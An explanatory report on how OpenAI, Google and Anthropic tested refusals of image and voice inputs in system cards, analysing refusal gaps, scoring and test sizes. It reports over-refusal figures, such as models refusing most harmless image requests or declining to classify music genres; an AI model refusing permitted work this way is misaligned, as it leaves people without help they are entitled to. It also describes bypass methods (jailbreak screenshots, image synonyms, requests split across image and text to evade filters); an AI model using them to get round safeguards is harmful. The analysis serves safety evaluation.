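# What AI developers disclosed about the safety of image and voice inputs, 2023 to 2025

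## What a refusal gap is and how images and speech reach a model

A refusal gap is the difference between two kinds of input in how often an AI chat model refuses harmful requests, when testers match the requests' content as closely as they can. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests when a user types them, and 80 when the user sends them as photographs of handwriting, the gap is 15 percentage points. Such gaps became a practical concern in September 2023, when OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) that its chatbot would accept pictures and spoken questions. Within the next six months, Google and Anthropic released chat models that accept images. All three companies published reports on how safely these models behave. These reports are the main public record of how the companies trained and tested the models for the new inputs.

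### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model starts out as a network that predicts the next word of a text and does not consistently refuse harmful requests. The developer then trains it to imitate examples of good answers, including polite refusals of such requests. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the network produces answers, people or another model grade them, and training makes the kinds of answers that were graded well more likely.

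Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the traditional aim is for a model to either comply in full or refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 model received two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

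A refusal is thus a learned response to features of the input, and it may not appear when the same meaning comes in an unfamiliar form. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its openly released Llama 3 models, reports that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, so Meta collected separate safety data for each. The same problem may arise with photographs, which are arguably further from typed English than typed French is.

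With GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI moved away from all-or-nothing refusals to what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. The reward for an answer is r = h × s, where h is its helpfulness and s its compliance with the content policy, each between 0 and 1. An answer that plainly breaks the policy gets no reward, however useful it is. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details can score well, and so can a refusal that points to a safe alternative. This makes refusals harder to count, because a model trained this way may withhold everything dangerous without producing anything that looks like a refusal.

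### Three routes for a picture or a voice

The oldest method converts the input to text before it reaches the language model. In ChatGPT's first voice mode, one model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered the transcript, and a third model read the answer aloud. In *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI gave the average delay as 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, and acknowledged that the language model could not observe tone, background noise or the presence of several speakers. Because the language model receives only text, it refuses a spoken request as it would the same request typed. A refusal gap can arise only where the transcript is wrong or leaves out something that mattered, such as a threatening tone. Writing inside a picture can be handled the same way, with software that reads text from images. But a photograph of an object has no text to extract, so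 another model would first have to describe it.

An adapter model takes in the picture more directly. Its builder adds an encoder to a finished language model. The encoder is a separate network that turns an image or a recording into lists of numbers summarising its contents. A small connecting network then translates those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) still describes this as the dominant way to build such systems, often with a connecting network of only a layer or two.

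The effect on refusals depends heavily on whether the developer also changes the language model while training its connection to the encoder. In its Llama 3 image experiments, Meta froze the language model and trained the encoder together with new layers that let the language model use information from the picture. These layers were inserted after every fourth layer of the original model, and in the largest version they added about 100 billion parameters. Meta chose this design partly because it guaranteed that performance on text alone would not change. Other developers continue training the language model on conversations about pictures, and if those conversations contain few harmful requests, the model can become less likely to refuse. Freezing the model preserves its refusals of typed requests, but it doesn't ensure that the model will refuse harmful requests made with pictures, because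 the encoder's output for a photograph of a bomb may not affect the model as the word "bomb" does.

A jointly trained model learns from text, images and sometimes audio together from the start. Google described its first Gemini models, in *Gemini* (2023), as "multimodal from the beginning", and OpenAI said of GPT-4o that a single neural network processes all its inputs and outputs. Joint training might help safety because a network in which the word "knife" and a picture of a knife share much of their internal representation might treat a harmful request the same way in either form. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained models of up to 3.5 billion parameters and found that mixing images in from the start preserved text performance better than adding them to a language model later. They measured prediction errors, however, and models learn to refuse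 in a later stage of training, where a developer may still rely mostly on typed examples.

The boundaries between these designs are less clear than the labels suggest. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, reserve "native" for models trained from scratch on all inputs at once, with no ready-made language model or image encoder. Gemini 1.0 only partly fits that definition because it took in sound as features from Google's separate Universal Speech Model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) treats nativeness as a matter of degree and says the field has no formal definition of it. It is unclear how to classify GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes initial training on text and images together but also compares the model with a "base language model".

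A speech model that takes in audio directly can still behave like a pipeline that transcribes the audio and then answers. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares two open direct-audio models with pipelines of this kind. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its pipeline, but Qwen2-Audio did not. OpenAI's recent voice system mixes the two designs. One model listens and speaks continuously and passes harder questions to a frontier model such as GPT-5.5 (Uberti and Malkani, 2026, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*). A model's design label is therefore a weak guide to how its refusals will behave, which only testing can show.

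### Two meanings of erosion

Erosion is the loss of refusals that a language model had before it gained image or audio input. People use the idea for two different measurements.

Erosion on typed requests means that the new model refuses typed requests less often than the old one did. To detect it, a tester gives both models the same typed requests, without images. Erosion across inputs means that the new model refuses a request less often when it is in an image or in speech than when it is typed. This is a refusal gap, and the tester needs only the new model to find it. The invented refusal rates below show how much the two kinds of erosion can differ.

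| | Typed requests, before image input | Typed requests, after image input | Same requests as images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Model B | 95% | 70% | 70% |

Model A has lost nothing on typed requests but has a gap of 35 points. Its developer could truthfully report that adding vision left typed refusals intact, which a hurried reader could mistake for reassurance about pictures. Model B has no gap but has lost 25 points on typed requests, a loss that the last two columns alone don't show. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found a pattern like Model A's in open adapter models, which kept their typed refusals but refused almost nothing in pictures. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) reports losses on typed requests, as in Model B.

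For a jointly trained model, the "before" column is missing because the network never had a text-only version. The developer can compare the model with a predecessor, but the two will differ in many other ways, any of which could explain a change in typed refusals. Most of the evidence then has to come from comparing the model's refusals across input types.

The word "transfer" is ambiguous in the same way, because OpenAI has used it for claims about different columns of the table. In the GPT-4V card, it referred to safety work inherited from GPT-4, including the finding that refusals of typed requests matched those of the base language model. In *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it referred to refusals carrying over from text to audio.

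### What a fair test has to hold equal

A matched comparison gives the same model the same requests through two kinds of input. For speech, testers usually convert typed test questions to audio with a speech synthesiser, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic voices may lack the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real use.

Keeping the content the same is harder with pictures. A tester can photograph the typed words or render them as an image, which keeps the content identical but mainly tests whether the model treats writing in an image as it treats typed text. OpenAI also replaced single words with pictures, such as a knife for "kill", which is closer to a new way of asking but more ambiguous. Xu and colleagues started with images instead. They collected about 20,500 harmful ones and had a model write a caption for each to serve as its typed counterpart.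 A caption can't include everything in a photograph, so the content of each pair is only approximately the same.

The way a test presents a harmful request in an image can change how often a model refuses it. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 472 harmful aims, each under eight image conditions and with three kinds of accompanying text. Given a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown, one of the models, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, refused 61.7% of the time when the image contained the harmful request in writing and 10.4% when the image depicted the harmful subject. Part of that difference may be because the model failed to infer the request from the picture. Whatever the cause, a single refusal rate for "image inputs" would hide the difference.

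### What the scores count

Developers often report the violation rate, the share of test prompts for which the model's answer breaks the developer's content policy. OpenAI instead reports not_unsafe, the share of answers that do not break policy, so a higher score is safer. The same change can look smaller as a not_unsafe score than as a violation rate. For example, when not_unsafe falls from 0.98 to 0.96, the violation rate doubles from 2% to 4%.

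The violation rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100 percent, because a model can respond without either refusing or committing a violation. For example, it may mistake a picture of a weapon for a garden tool and answer accordingly. A model that reads images poorly therefore scores well on a safety test that measures violations, and a later version with better vision may score worse for that reason alone.

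Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, has to be measured alongside violations because a model could reach a violation rate of zero by refusing everything. Measurements by Li and colleagues show why this matters for images in particular. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, refused 85.6% of harmful typed requests sent alone and 95.6% of the same requests sent with a blank image, which contains no evidence of harm. It also refused 41.6% of harmless questions when they came with a harmful picture, against 6.1% with no picture. Without the results for harmless questions, the rise in refusals of harmful requests would look like better judgement about images, but the model may only have become more cautious whenever an image was present.

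Where the refusal happens also matters. A model-level mitigation is a safeguard trained into the model itself. A system-level mitigation is separate from the model, such as a filter that reads text out of an uploaded image and blocks the request if the words break policy. Meta tested Llama 3 with and without its own filter, Llama Guard, and found more violations and fewer refusals without it. A filter can thus close a gap that is still present in the model. This may be good enough for a chatbot user, but a figure for the whole system does not show whether refusals the model learned from text carry over to pictures. Outsiders who use a closed model through its developer's service usually cannot switch the filters off to test this.

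### The system card

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Google and Anthropic often call theirs a model card, and some of the material appears in longer technical reports. OpenAI credited the form to the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, and to the system cards that Meta introduced in 2022. The developer usually writes the card for the model's release and may include findings from outside experts it invited to attack the model.

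Publication was voluntary in these years. OpenAI presented the GPT-4o card as consistent with its "voluntary commitments to the White House", and each company decided for itself which tests to run and which numbers to print. The main documents are these:

- September 2023: OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V, on image input.
- December 2023: Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0, on text, images, audio and video.
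- March 2024: Anthropic's model card for the Claude 3 family, on text and images.
- August 2024: OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, mainly on speech.
- 2025: Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, on text, images, audio and video.

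## OpenAI on GPT-4V: extra training and filters can close the gap for images

In its September 2023 GPT-4V card, OpenAI treated images largely as a new route to harms it already knew from text. A user could photograph a forbidden question instead of typing it, or replace the incriminating word with a picture. OpenAI converted typed tests and training examples into images, trained the model to refuse those too, and added a filter for writing inside pictures. It then reported refusal rates of 97% or higher. If those rates hold in ordinary use, developers can find and fix a refusal gap for images before release.

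The plan depended on the model still refusing typed requests. OpenAI wrote that in internal tests GPT-4V's refusals of these requests were "equivalent to our base language model". That would mean refusals had not weakened, but OpenAI did not give either model's refusal rate, name the tests or explain what the base language model was. GPT-4V went through the same training process as GPT-4, so OpenAI may have compared two versions of nearly the same network, in which case equal refusals would be unsurprising.

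OpenAI argued that these inherited refusals let it focus on the new risks. It was most concerned about requests whose text and image are harmless separately but harmful together, pictures of people, and images containing text written to defeat the model's safeguards.

### Turning typed attacks into images

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, often through long and convoluted instructions. ChatGPT's users had invented many of them by 2023. OpenAI converted what it called a comprehensive set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots, to test whether jailbreaks the model had learned to resist as text would work as images. Because the words stay the same, this is close to a matched comparison, but the text of the card gives no refusal rate for the typed originals.

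The second test used what OpenAI called image synonyms, pictures that stand in for words. OpenAI took the typed prompts it had used to test GPT-4 on self-harm and on erotic or violent material, and replaced words in each prompt with up to two pictures. It wanted to make sure that images "did not offer an easy way to bypass our text-only mitigations". The model has to work out which word each picture replaces, so this test demands more understanding than a screenshot does. The results are also harder to interpret, because a harmless answer may only mean that the model misread the picture.

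### How OpenAI made the training examples

OpenAI also used image synonyms to train the model on requests for help with illicit behaviour. It took its existing collection of typed requests, asked GPT-4 to pick out the two most harmful short phrases in each, and replaced those phrases with pictures from the web. In OpenAI's example, "how do i kill the people?" has a picture of a knife in place of "kill" and a picture of people in place of "people".

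Human reviewers then checked that the examples had kept their meaning and discarded poor substitutions. Finally, OpenAI combined the examples with various system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. This was meant to train the model to keep refusing under different instructions.

The method suits OpenAI's problem because the training examples reward the model for interpreting text and pictures together. Once pictures replace some of the words, the remaining text, "how do i" and "the", is harmless on its own, and so is a picture of a kitchen knife. A safeguard that checks the text and the picture separately would pass both, so the model can refuse reliably only if it combines them.

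The method is also limited because every example begins as a typed sentence with a word or two cut out. A real user might instead photograph a half-assembled device, showing details that no short phrase would contain, and ask what to do next. The card does not describe how OpenAI built the test prompts for illicit advice. If OpenAI built them the same way as the training examples, a high score would show that the model had learned this pattern, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the model handles other kinds of photographs.

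OpenAI also trained GPT-4V to avoid ungrounded inferences, its term for conclusions that the picture cannot support, such as a stranger's job or personality type. The training examples came from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Human reviewers checked these examples too, and the model learned to answer them with a one-sentence apology.

### What the refusal rates show

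OpenAI found that after this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences. It also refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person in a photograph, and its rate of correct identifications fell to 0%. That test used public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of OpenAI's employees to represent private individuals.

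Only the figure for illicit advice directly tests whether refusals learned from text carry over to images. Requests to identify someone in a photograph, or to guess a stranger's personality from their face, have no real text equivalent because they depend on the image. For both, OpenAI wrote a new rule for images and trained the model to follow it. Those results are good evidence that a model can be taught such rules, but they do not measure the gap between refusals of text and image requests.

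For illicit advice, the refusal rate for the same requests in typed form is again missing. If GPT-4V refused 99.5% of the typed requests, then its 97.2% refusal rate for images means it failed to refuse more than five times as many requests when they came as pictures. If it refused 97% of the typed requests, there was no gap.

The size of the test also matters, but OpenAI did not publish it. The test for illicit advice may have used 36 prompts, the smallest number that can produce 97.2%, with one failure. The card's two other percentages for illicit advice, 44.4% and 72.2%, also correspond to whole numbers out of 36. For ungrounded inferences, the published 7.5%, 50% and 100% all fit a test of 40 prompts. Larger tests could give the same percentages, so these figures only suggest the test sizes. With 36 prompts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 97.2% refusal rate would run from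 about 85% to nearly 100%. With 1,000 prompts, it would run from about 96% to 98%.

Those other percentages measure the style of the refusals, which OpenAI counted as correct only if the refusal was concise. The share with the correct style rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences. A wordy refusal has more room to include part of what the user asked for, though it isn't necessarily unsafe. The training was also less complete than the refusal rates suggest, since the model refused every request for an ungrounded inference but only half of those refusals had the intended style.

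The card gives no matching figure for over-refusal, so it doesn't rule out that the 97.2% partly reflects a general tendency to refuse requests involving images. OpenAI described its refusals about people in images as "fairly broad but imperfect" and had already seen that they could block useful requests. Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind people, had been testing GPT-4V since March 2023, and its users repeatedly asked for descriptions of the faces of people they met.

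### A filter for writing inside pictures

In addition to the training, OpenAI added a second layer, a filter outside the model for images that contain text. It ran each image through optical character recognition, software that extracts written text from a picture, and then calculated moderation scores, which estimate how likely the text is to break the content rules. If a user uploads a picture of the words "How do I build a bomb?", the software extracts the sentence and the system can judge it much as it would judge typed text.

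OpenAI argued elsewhere in the card that moving a jailbreak into an image makes it infeasible to find with text-based searches, so safety would have to rely on the model's own visual abilities. Text recognition partly solves this problem by making those searches possible again when the writing is legible. It doesn't help with a picture of a knife, which has no text to extract, but the image-synonym training was meant to cover that case.

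A request split between the image and the typed message could still get past the filter. For example, the image might contain only the name of a chemical while the user types "how do I make this?", and neither part is alarming alone. OpenAI scored the text from the image and checked the typed prompt, but did not say whether it ever scored the two as one passage. It also did not publish how often the filter missed harmful text or flagged harmless text.

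OpenAI reached its internal target of a 100% refusal rate on screenshots, and it credited the result to the trained model and the "refusal system" together. A good enough filter could have produced that rate even if the model itself had refused none of the screenshots. A later section covers how far closed models rely on such filters.

OpenAI also left unclear how hard the screenshots were to catch. It described testing screenshots of known jailbreaks, but reported the 100% for "screenshots of a text refusal dataset". That dataset could consist of plain harmful questions, which are easier to catch with a moderation score than a jailbreak that disguises its purpose.

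### What the red teamers found

OpenAI also asked outside experts to probe the model by hand. Their findings are examples without counts, but some show behaviour that the percentages don't capture. OpenAI reported that the model usually refused when a user typed the name of a well-known hate group, but sometimes wrote songs or poems praising a hate figure or group when the user supplied a picture and no name. This difference between typed names and pictures looks very much like a refusal gap.

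Recognition explains at least part of it, since a model can't cite a symbol's hateful meaning as grounds for refusing to praise it if it doesn't recognize that meaning. Little-known names, such as the red teamers' example "Totenwaffen", could also get past the model when typed. When shown the Templar cross, GPT-4V gave its medieval meaning without mentioning that US hate groups have adopted it. OpenAI added refusals for some of the more obvious cases but acknowledged that it had not covered them all.

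OpenAI noted that GPT-4V's errors on chemistry images limited its usefulness for dangerous work. The model misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine from drawings of their molecular structure. It gave instructions for making isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid, but they were wrong.

### The image tests in later system cards

Readers can follow image safety over three years through OpenAI's later cards, though the tests differ. The cards also report a different measure, not_unsafe, so their scores are not comparable with the 97.2% refusal rate of 2023. They put typed and image results in separate tables, none of which shows the same requests in both forms.

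The o1 card comes fairly close. For the release of o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, OpenAI (2024) tested it and GPT-4o on harmful and harmless requests that combined text and images. GPT-4o scored 0.99 for safety but answered only 48% of the harmless requests. o1 answered 96% of them, but its safety score was 0.96, which means roughly four times as many violations. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi called GPT-4o "insanely cautious" and wondered whether o1 had better judgement or was just less cautious. To find out, thezvi wanted o1 brought up to a safety score of 0.99 and tested again on the harmless requests.

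Three months later, in the card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) listed all three models, and three categories of harm appear under the same names in its typed and image results. Placing them side by side gives the nearest thing to a published refusal gap for images in OpenAI's cards:

| | GPT-4o, typed | GPT-4o, with images | o1, typed | o1, with images | GPT-4.5, typed | GPT-4.5, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
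| Sexual exploitation (not_unsafe) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.969 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Self-harm, intent (not_unsafe) | 1.00 | 0.986 | 1.00 | 0.972 | 1.00 | 0.977 |
| Self-harm, instructions (not_unsafe) | 0.99 | 0.992 | 1.00 | 0.951 | 1.00 | 0.958 |
| Harmless requests answered, all topics | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The largest differences are in requests for self-harm instructions, where o1 and GPT-4.5 both scored perfectly on typed prompts but broke policy in 4% to 5% of cases with images. Greater caution does not seem to eliminate the gap, since GPT-4.5 refused more than two thirds of the harmless image requests and still did worse with images than with text in both self-harm categories.

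These gaps may not be real, because OpenAI did not indicate that the typed and image requests matched, and the image prompts could have been harder. Small differences also mean very little. For example, in the o1 card, GPT-4o scored 0.98 on typed prompts in both self-harm categories, so it looked slightly safer with images than with text. In the GPT-4.5 card, its typed scores had risen to 1.00 and 0.99 while its image scores had not changed, so for self-harm intent it now looked safer with text.

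The overall image score of 0.99 that OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 is also hard to reconcile with the model's scores in the three categories. With the category weights that reproduce the overall scores of GPT-4o and o1, GPT-4.5 would score about 0.97. OpenAI may have changed the mix of prompts or counted some that fall outside the three categories.

In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) replaced this image test with one that has six categories. ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, scored between 0.979 and 0.995, and OpenAI's earlier o3 model scored between 0.931 and 1.00. The new table has no column for harmless requests, so it doesn't show the trade-off that was clear with GPT-4o and o1.

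The same card shows how much the choice of typed test matters. For self-harm, ChatGPT agent scored 0.993 with images. It scored 1.00 on OpenAI's standard typed test, which would make images look very slightly less safe. On a newer typed test with longer and more difficult conversations, it scored 0.908 for intent and 0.947 for instructions, which would make images look clearly safer. Although the scores all come from the same model, neither comparison measures the gap between image and typed inputs.

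Image scores from GPT-5 onwards reflect OpenAI's move from refusals to safe-completions. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for what appears to be the same image test. GPT-5's reasoning version scores 98.8% for illicit content and 100% for attack planning, against 94.6% and 95.6% for GPT-4o, but it is two points behind GPT-4o on hate. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI reported that the reasoning version had become worse at handling self-harm prompts with images and said it was working on improvements.

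The most consequential change came in April 2026 with OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), whose image test covers only hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. OpenAI said it had removed the image tests for illicit requests and attack planning because its general tests for disallowed content already measured those harms, but it did not say whether the general tests contain any images. The 97.2% figure from 2023, the most relevant number that OpenAI published about GPT-4V, concerned illicit advice, as did the image-synonym training behind it, so the new card has no identifiable successor to that figure.

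GPT-5.5 scored between 0.981 and 0.987 on what remained, and OpenAI described the small declines from earlier models as not statistically significant. As in 2023, it did not state the number of prompts. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.999 for hate in images, up from 0.981 in GPT-5.5's own card. OpenAI warns that comparison scores come from the latest version of each model and can differ from those at launch. Still, the increase of 0.018 is larger than most of the differences between models in the table.

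GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 0.989 for self-harm with images and 0.945 with typed prompts. This difference does not establish that images had become the safer input, because OpenAI had built the typed test around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also cautioned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reuses the 2025 image test and reports a general improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, although the score for hate fell by an amount that was not statistically significant.

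For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also tried to estimate how often the model would break policy in everyday use. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the final reply in each, and graded the replies automatically. OpenAI predicted, for example, that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. It excluded multimodal conversations, which could have shown how the model responds to the photographs and screenshots that people actually upload.

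## OpenAI on GPT-4o: refusals learned in text carry over to speech

In the GPT-4o card of August 2024, OpenAI tested the model on the same requests in text and in speech and published both sets of scores, a comparison it did not publish for images. It reported "high text to audio transference of refusals" for content that its policies already prohibited, and concluded that the safety training for GPT-4o's text answers had carried over to its spoken ones. None of the three companies made a stronger claim of transfer in these years.

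The figures behind the claim are harder to interpret because one of the card's two tables for this comparison shows speech as slightly less safe than text, while the other shows it as slightly safer.

OpenAI needed the comparison because GPT-4o takes in speech directly. Advanced Voice Mode, which GPT-4o powered, dropped the transcription step of ChatGPT's first voice mode. That cut the average delay to about 320 milliseconds, but spoken requests were no longer guaranteed to meet the same refusals as typed ones.

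### Reading typed tests aloud

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's spoken answers with its existing safety tests for text. Its speech synthesiser, Voice Engine, converted each prompt to audio, and GPT-4o received the recording and answered in speech. OpenAI then graded a transcript of the answer with the rule-based classifier it uses for typed answers. Because the prompts' wording and the grader are the same for text and speech, a difference in scores is unlikely to come from harder prompts. That possibility was the main doubt about OpenAI's image scores.

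The comparison still changes both the request and the answer from text to speech. Spoken answers may be shorter than typed ones, which would leave less room for dangerous detail. GPT-4o could then score as safer in speech even if it were no better at recognising harmful requests. Testing spoken requests with typed answers would have isolated the effect of the input, but OpenAI reported no such test.

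Some typed prompts also make little sense when a synthesiser reads them aloud. OpenAI gave the example of a mathematics question full of function notation, and expected similar trouble with code and with text that relies on spacing or symbols. It generally left out or rewrote such inputs, but did not say how many safety prompts this affected. Some typed jailbreaks depend on unusual formatting, so if OpenAI dropped or simplified those, the spoken test would have been easier than the typed one.

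OpenAI did not establish that refusals learned only from text appeared in speech without further training, although the word "transference" suggests this. Its safety training included audio, and it taught the model to refuse some requests that only make sense with audio, such as naming a speaker from their voice. OpenAI did not disclose whether the audio training also included spoken requests for things like help with a crime. If it did, that training could have produced the same scores without refusals carrying over from text. OpenAI also didn't explain why refusals would carry over, though training one network on text and audio together is a possible cause.

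### Two tables that disagree

OpenAI gives four numbers in the main text of the card, directly below the claim of strong transfer. The second row, not_overrefuse, is the share of harmless requests the model does not refuse.

| Main text | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| not_unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| not_overrefuse | 0.81 | 0.82 |

By these figures, speech is a little less safe than text. The violation rate rises from 5% for text to 7% for speech, a relative increase of 40%, while the model answers about one more harmless request in every hundred.

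OpenAI then refers readers to an appendix for further results. It describes the method there in almost the same words, but the scores are different:

| Appendix | Voice Mode model, typed | Voice Mode model, spoken | GPT-4o already in use, typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| not_unsafe | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| not_overrefuse | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content involving minors (not_unsafe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
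| Illegal sexual content (not_unsafe) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Extremist propaganda (not_unsafe) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Violent illicit behaviour (not_unsafe) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour (not_unsafe) | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Self-harm (not_unsafe) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In this table, speech is at least as safe as text in every category. The violation rate for typed requests is 5% in the main text and 1% in the appendix, and the model refuses 19% of harmless typed requests in one table and 11% in the other. The scores therefore differ more between the two tables than between typing and speaking.

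OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. The copy of the card that it posted to a public archive of research papers has the lower figures in its main text, again without comment. The version on OpenAI's website gives the appendix's figures in both places and does not include 0.95 or 0.93.

The website version makes it plausible that the lower figures come from an older model or test, and that OpenAI replaced them in only one version of the card. The versions also differ elsewhere, such as in the number of tasks in tests by METR, an independent evaluation organisation (86 in the PDF, 77 on the website). But the lower figures could also come from a deliberately harder set of prompts, which would make them more informative. Averaging the two tables would make no sense without knowing which explanation is true.

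Both tables are evidence against a large gap between text and speech. A collapse like the one Xu and colleagues found in open adapter models would be obvious in either table. Even if the main-text figures come from only 100 prompts for each input, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the increase in violations at no more than about 9 percentage points. It remains uncertain whether GPT-4o had a small gap or none.

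The appendix also offers some evidence on whether safety eroded for typed requests. The Voice Mode model matched the GPT-4o already in use on overall safety, but it handled sexual content involving minors better and non-violent illicit behaviour worse. Both models are versions of GPT-4o, so the comparison does not show how either differs from a text-only predecessor.

In both tables GPT-4o answered at least as many harmless requests by voice as in text, so greater caution does not explain its safety in speech. But OpenAI took these requests from typed tests, so they can't have included questions about a sound itself. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports that the model often declined ordinary tasks of this kind, such as classifying the genre of music.

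### How many prompts the comparison needs

OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts behind either table, so it is hard to tell whether the difference between 0.95 and 0.93 reflects a real weakness or chance.

Suppose the true violation rates are 5% for typed requests and 7% for spoken ones, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the tester draws separate prompts for each input, the number needed per input is approximately

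n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and the 0.02 is the difference to detect. Halving that difference would roughly quadruple the number of prompts needed. With 500 prompts per input instead of 2,200, the 95% interval for the observed difference would run from about 1 point fewer violations in speech to 5 points more. That range includes both no gap and a violation rate twice as high in speech.

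OpenAI appears to have used the same prompts for text and speech, which can greatly reduce the number a test needs. That number depends on how many prompts produced a violation in only one form. If every prompt that failed in text also failed in speech, and speech added some new failures, about 400 prompts would be enough. If failures in text and speech were unrelated, the tester would again need about 2,200. OpenAI could have shown which case was closer to the truth by publishing how many prompts failed only when typed and how many failed only when spoken.

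Rounding adds to the uncertainty in the appendix's scores. Scores of 0.994 and 0.996 would appear as 0.99 and 1.0, so the apparent advantage of speech could be as small as two answers in a thousand.

### Real voices and poor recordings

A synthesiser produces clear, uninterrupted speech, which is probably the easiest kind for a model to handle. OpenAI did test one difference between synthesised speech and real users' speech, the speaker's accent. It generated prompts with three of its own preset voices and 27 voices sampled from people in many countries, then compared how consistently the model refused. It found no variation in safety behaviour between voices.

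That result covers accents in English only, as OpenAI noted in the website version. OpenAI published no comparison of refusals in text and speech for other languages. Such a comparison would be useful, given the trouble Meta had with other languages in Llama 3.

Recording conditions are a more serious concern. OpenAI reported "anecdotal evidence of decreases in safety robustness" with low-quality input audio, background noise or echoes. It observed similar decreases when someone interrupted the model's speech, intentionally or not. OpenAI gave no rates and listed the problem among those for which its safeguards were "nascent or still in development".

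These conditions are normal for a voice assistant, since people use one in kitchens and cars and talk over it. The published scores describe GPT-4o under good conditions, and OpenAI's own observations suggest that it refuses less reliably under worse ones. A later section covers outside tests of voice models, which address how large the difference is.

### Filters around the voice model

OpenAI also placed filters around the model. It transcribed the user's speech and the model's spoken answer, ran its existing text moderation system on the transcripts, and blocked the answer if the system detected harmful language in certain high-severity categories. This restores some of the protection of the old transcription pipeline, although GPT-4o still responds to the sound itself.

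A separate rule covers erotic and violent content, which OpenAI thought might be more evocative or harmful when spoken than when written. The system checks a transcript of the user's request and blocks the answer if the user asked for such content. OpenAI did not design this filter for nonverbal sounds, such as screams or gunshots, though it cited some evidence that GPT-4o refuses to produce sound effects in general.

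OpenAI does not say whether any of these filters were active when it compared typed and spoken requests. If they were, they could have hidden a gap between how the model itself handles the two. OpenAI attributes the scores to training carrying over from text to speech, which suggests that the filters were off.

OpenAI also allowed the model to speak only in preset voices it had made with actors, and trained a classifier to stop the output if the voice changed. In rare cases during testing, the model had begun to imitate the user's voice. In one recording, it exclaimed "No!" and continued the sentence in a voice like the red teamer's. OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages from users in noisy places.

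The classifier caught 100% of meaningful deviations in OpenAI's internal tests. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI warned that the classifier might end conversations unnecessarily when the user was not speaking English. The classifier guards against impersonation and fraud, so these results don't show that the model refuses harmful spoken requests.

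### Rules that exist only for voices

Some requests depend on the sound of a voice, so they have no typed counterpart. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify speakers by voice, but it can still answer based on what they say. The model should name Abraham Lincoln as the source of the words when an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", but refuse to name a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence.

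The share of correct refusals rose from 0.83 in an early version of the model to 0.98 in the later one. The share of permitted requests that the model answered also rose, from 0.70 to 0.83, though it still wrongly refused about one in six. The training therefore made the model better at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

OpenAI also applied GPT-4V's rule against ungrounded inferences to GPT-4o. The model should refuse to judge how intelligent a speaker is, but it may give a hedged answer about an accent, because an accent is audible. On a test that combined both kinds of question, the share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI did not break down the remaining 16% into improper guesses, needless refusals and missing hedges.

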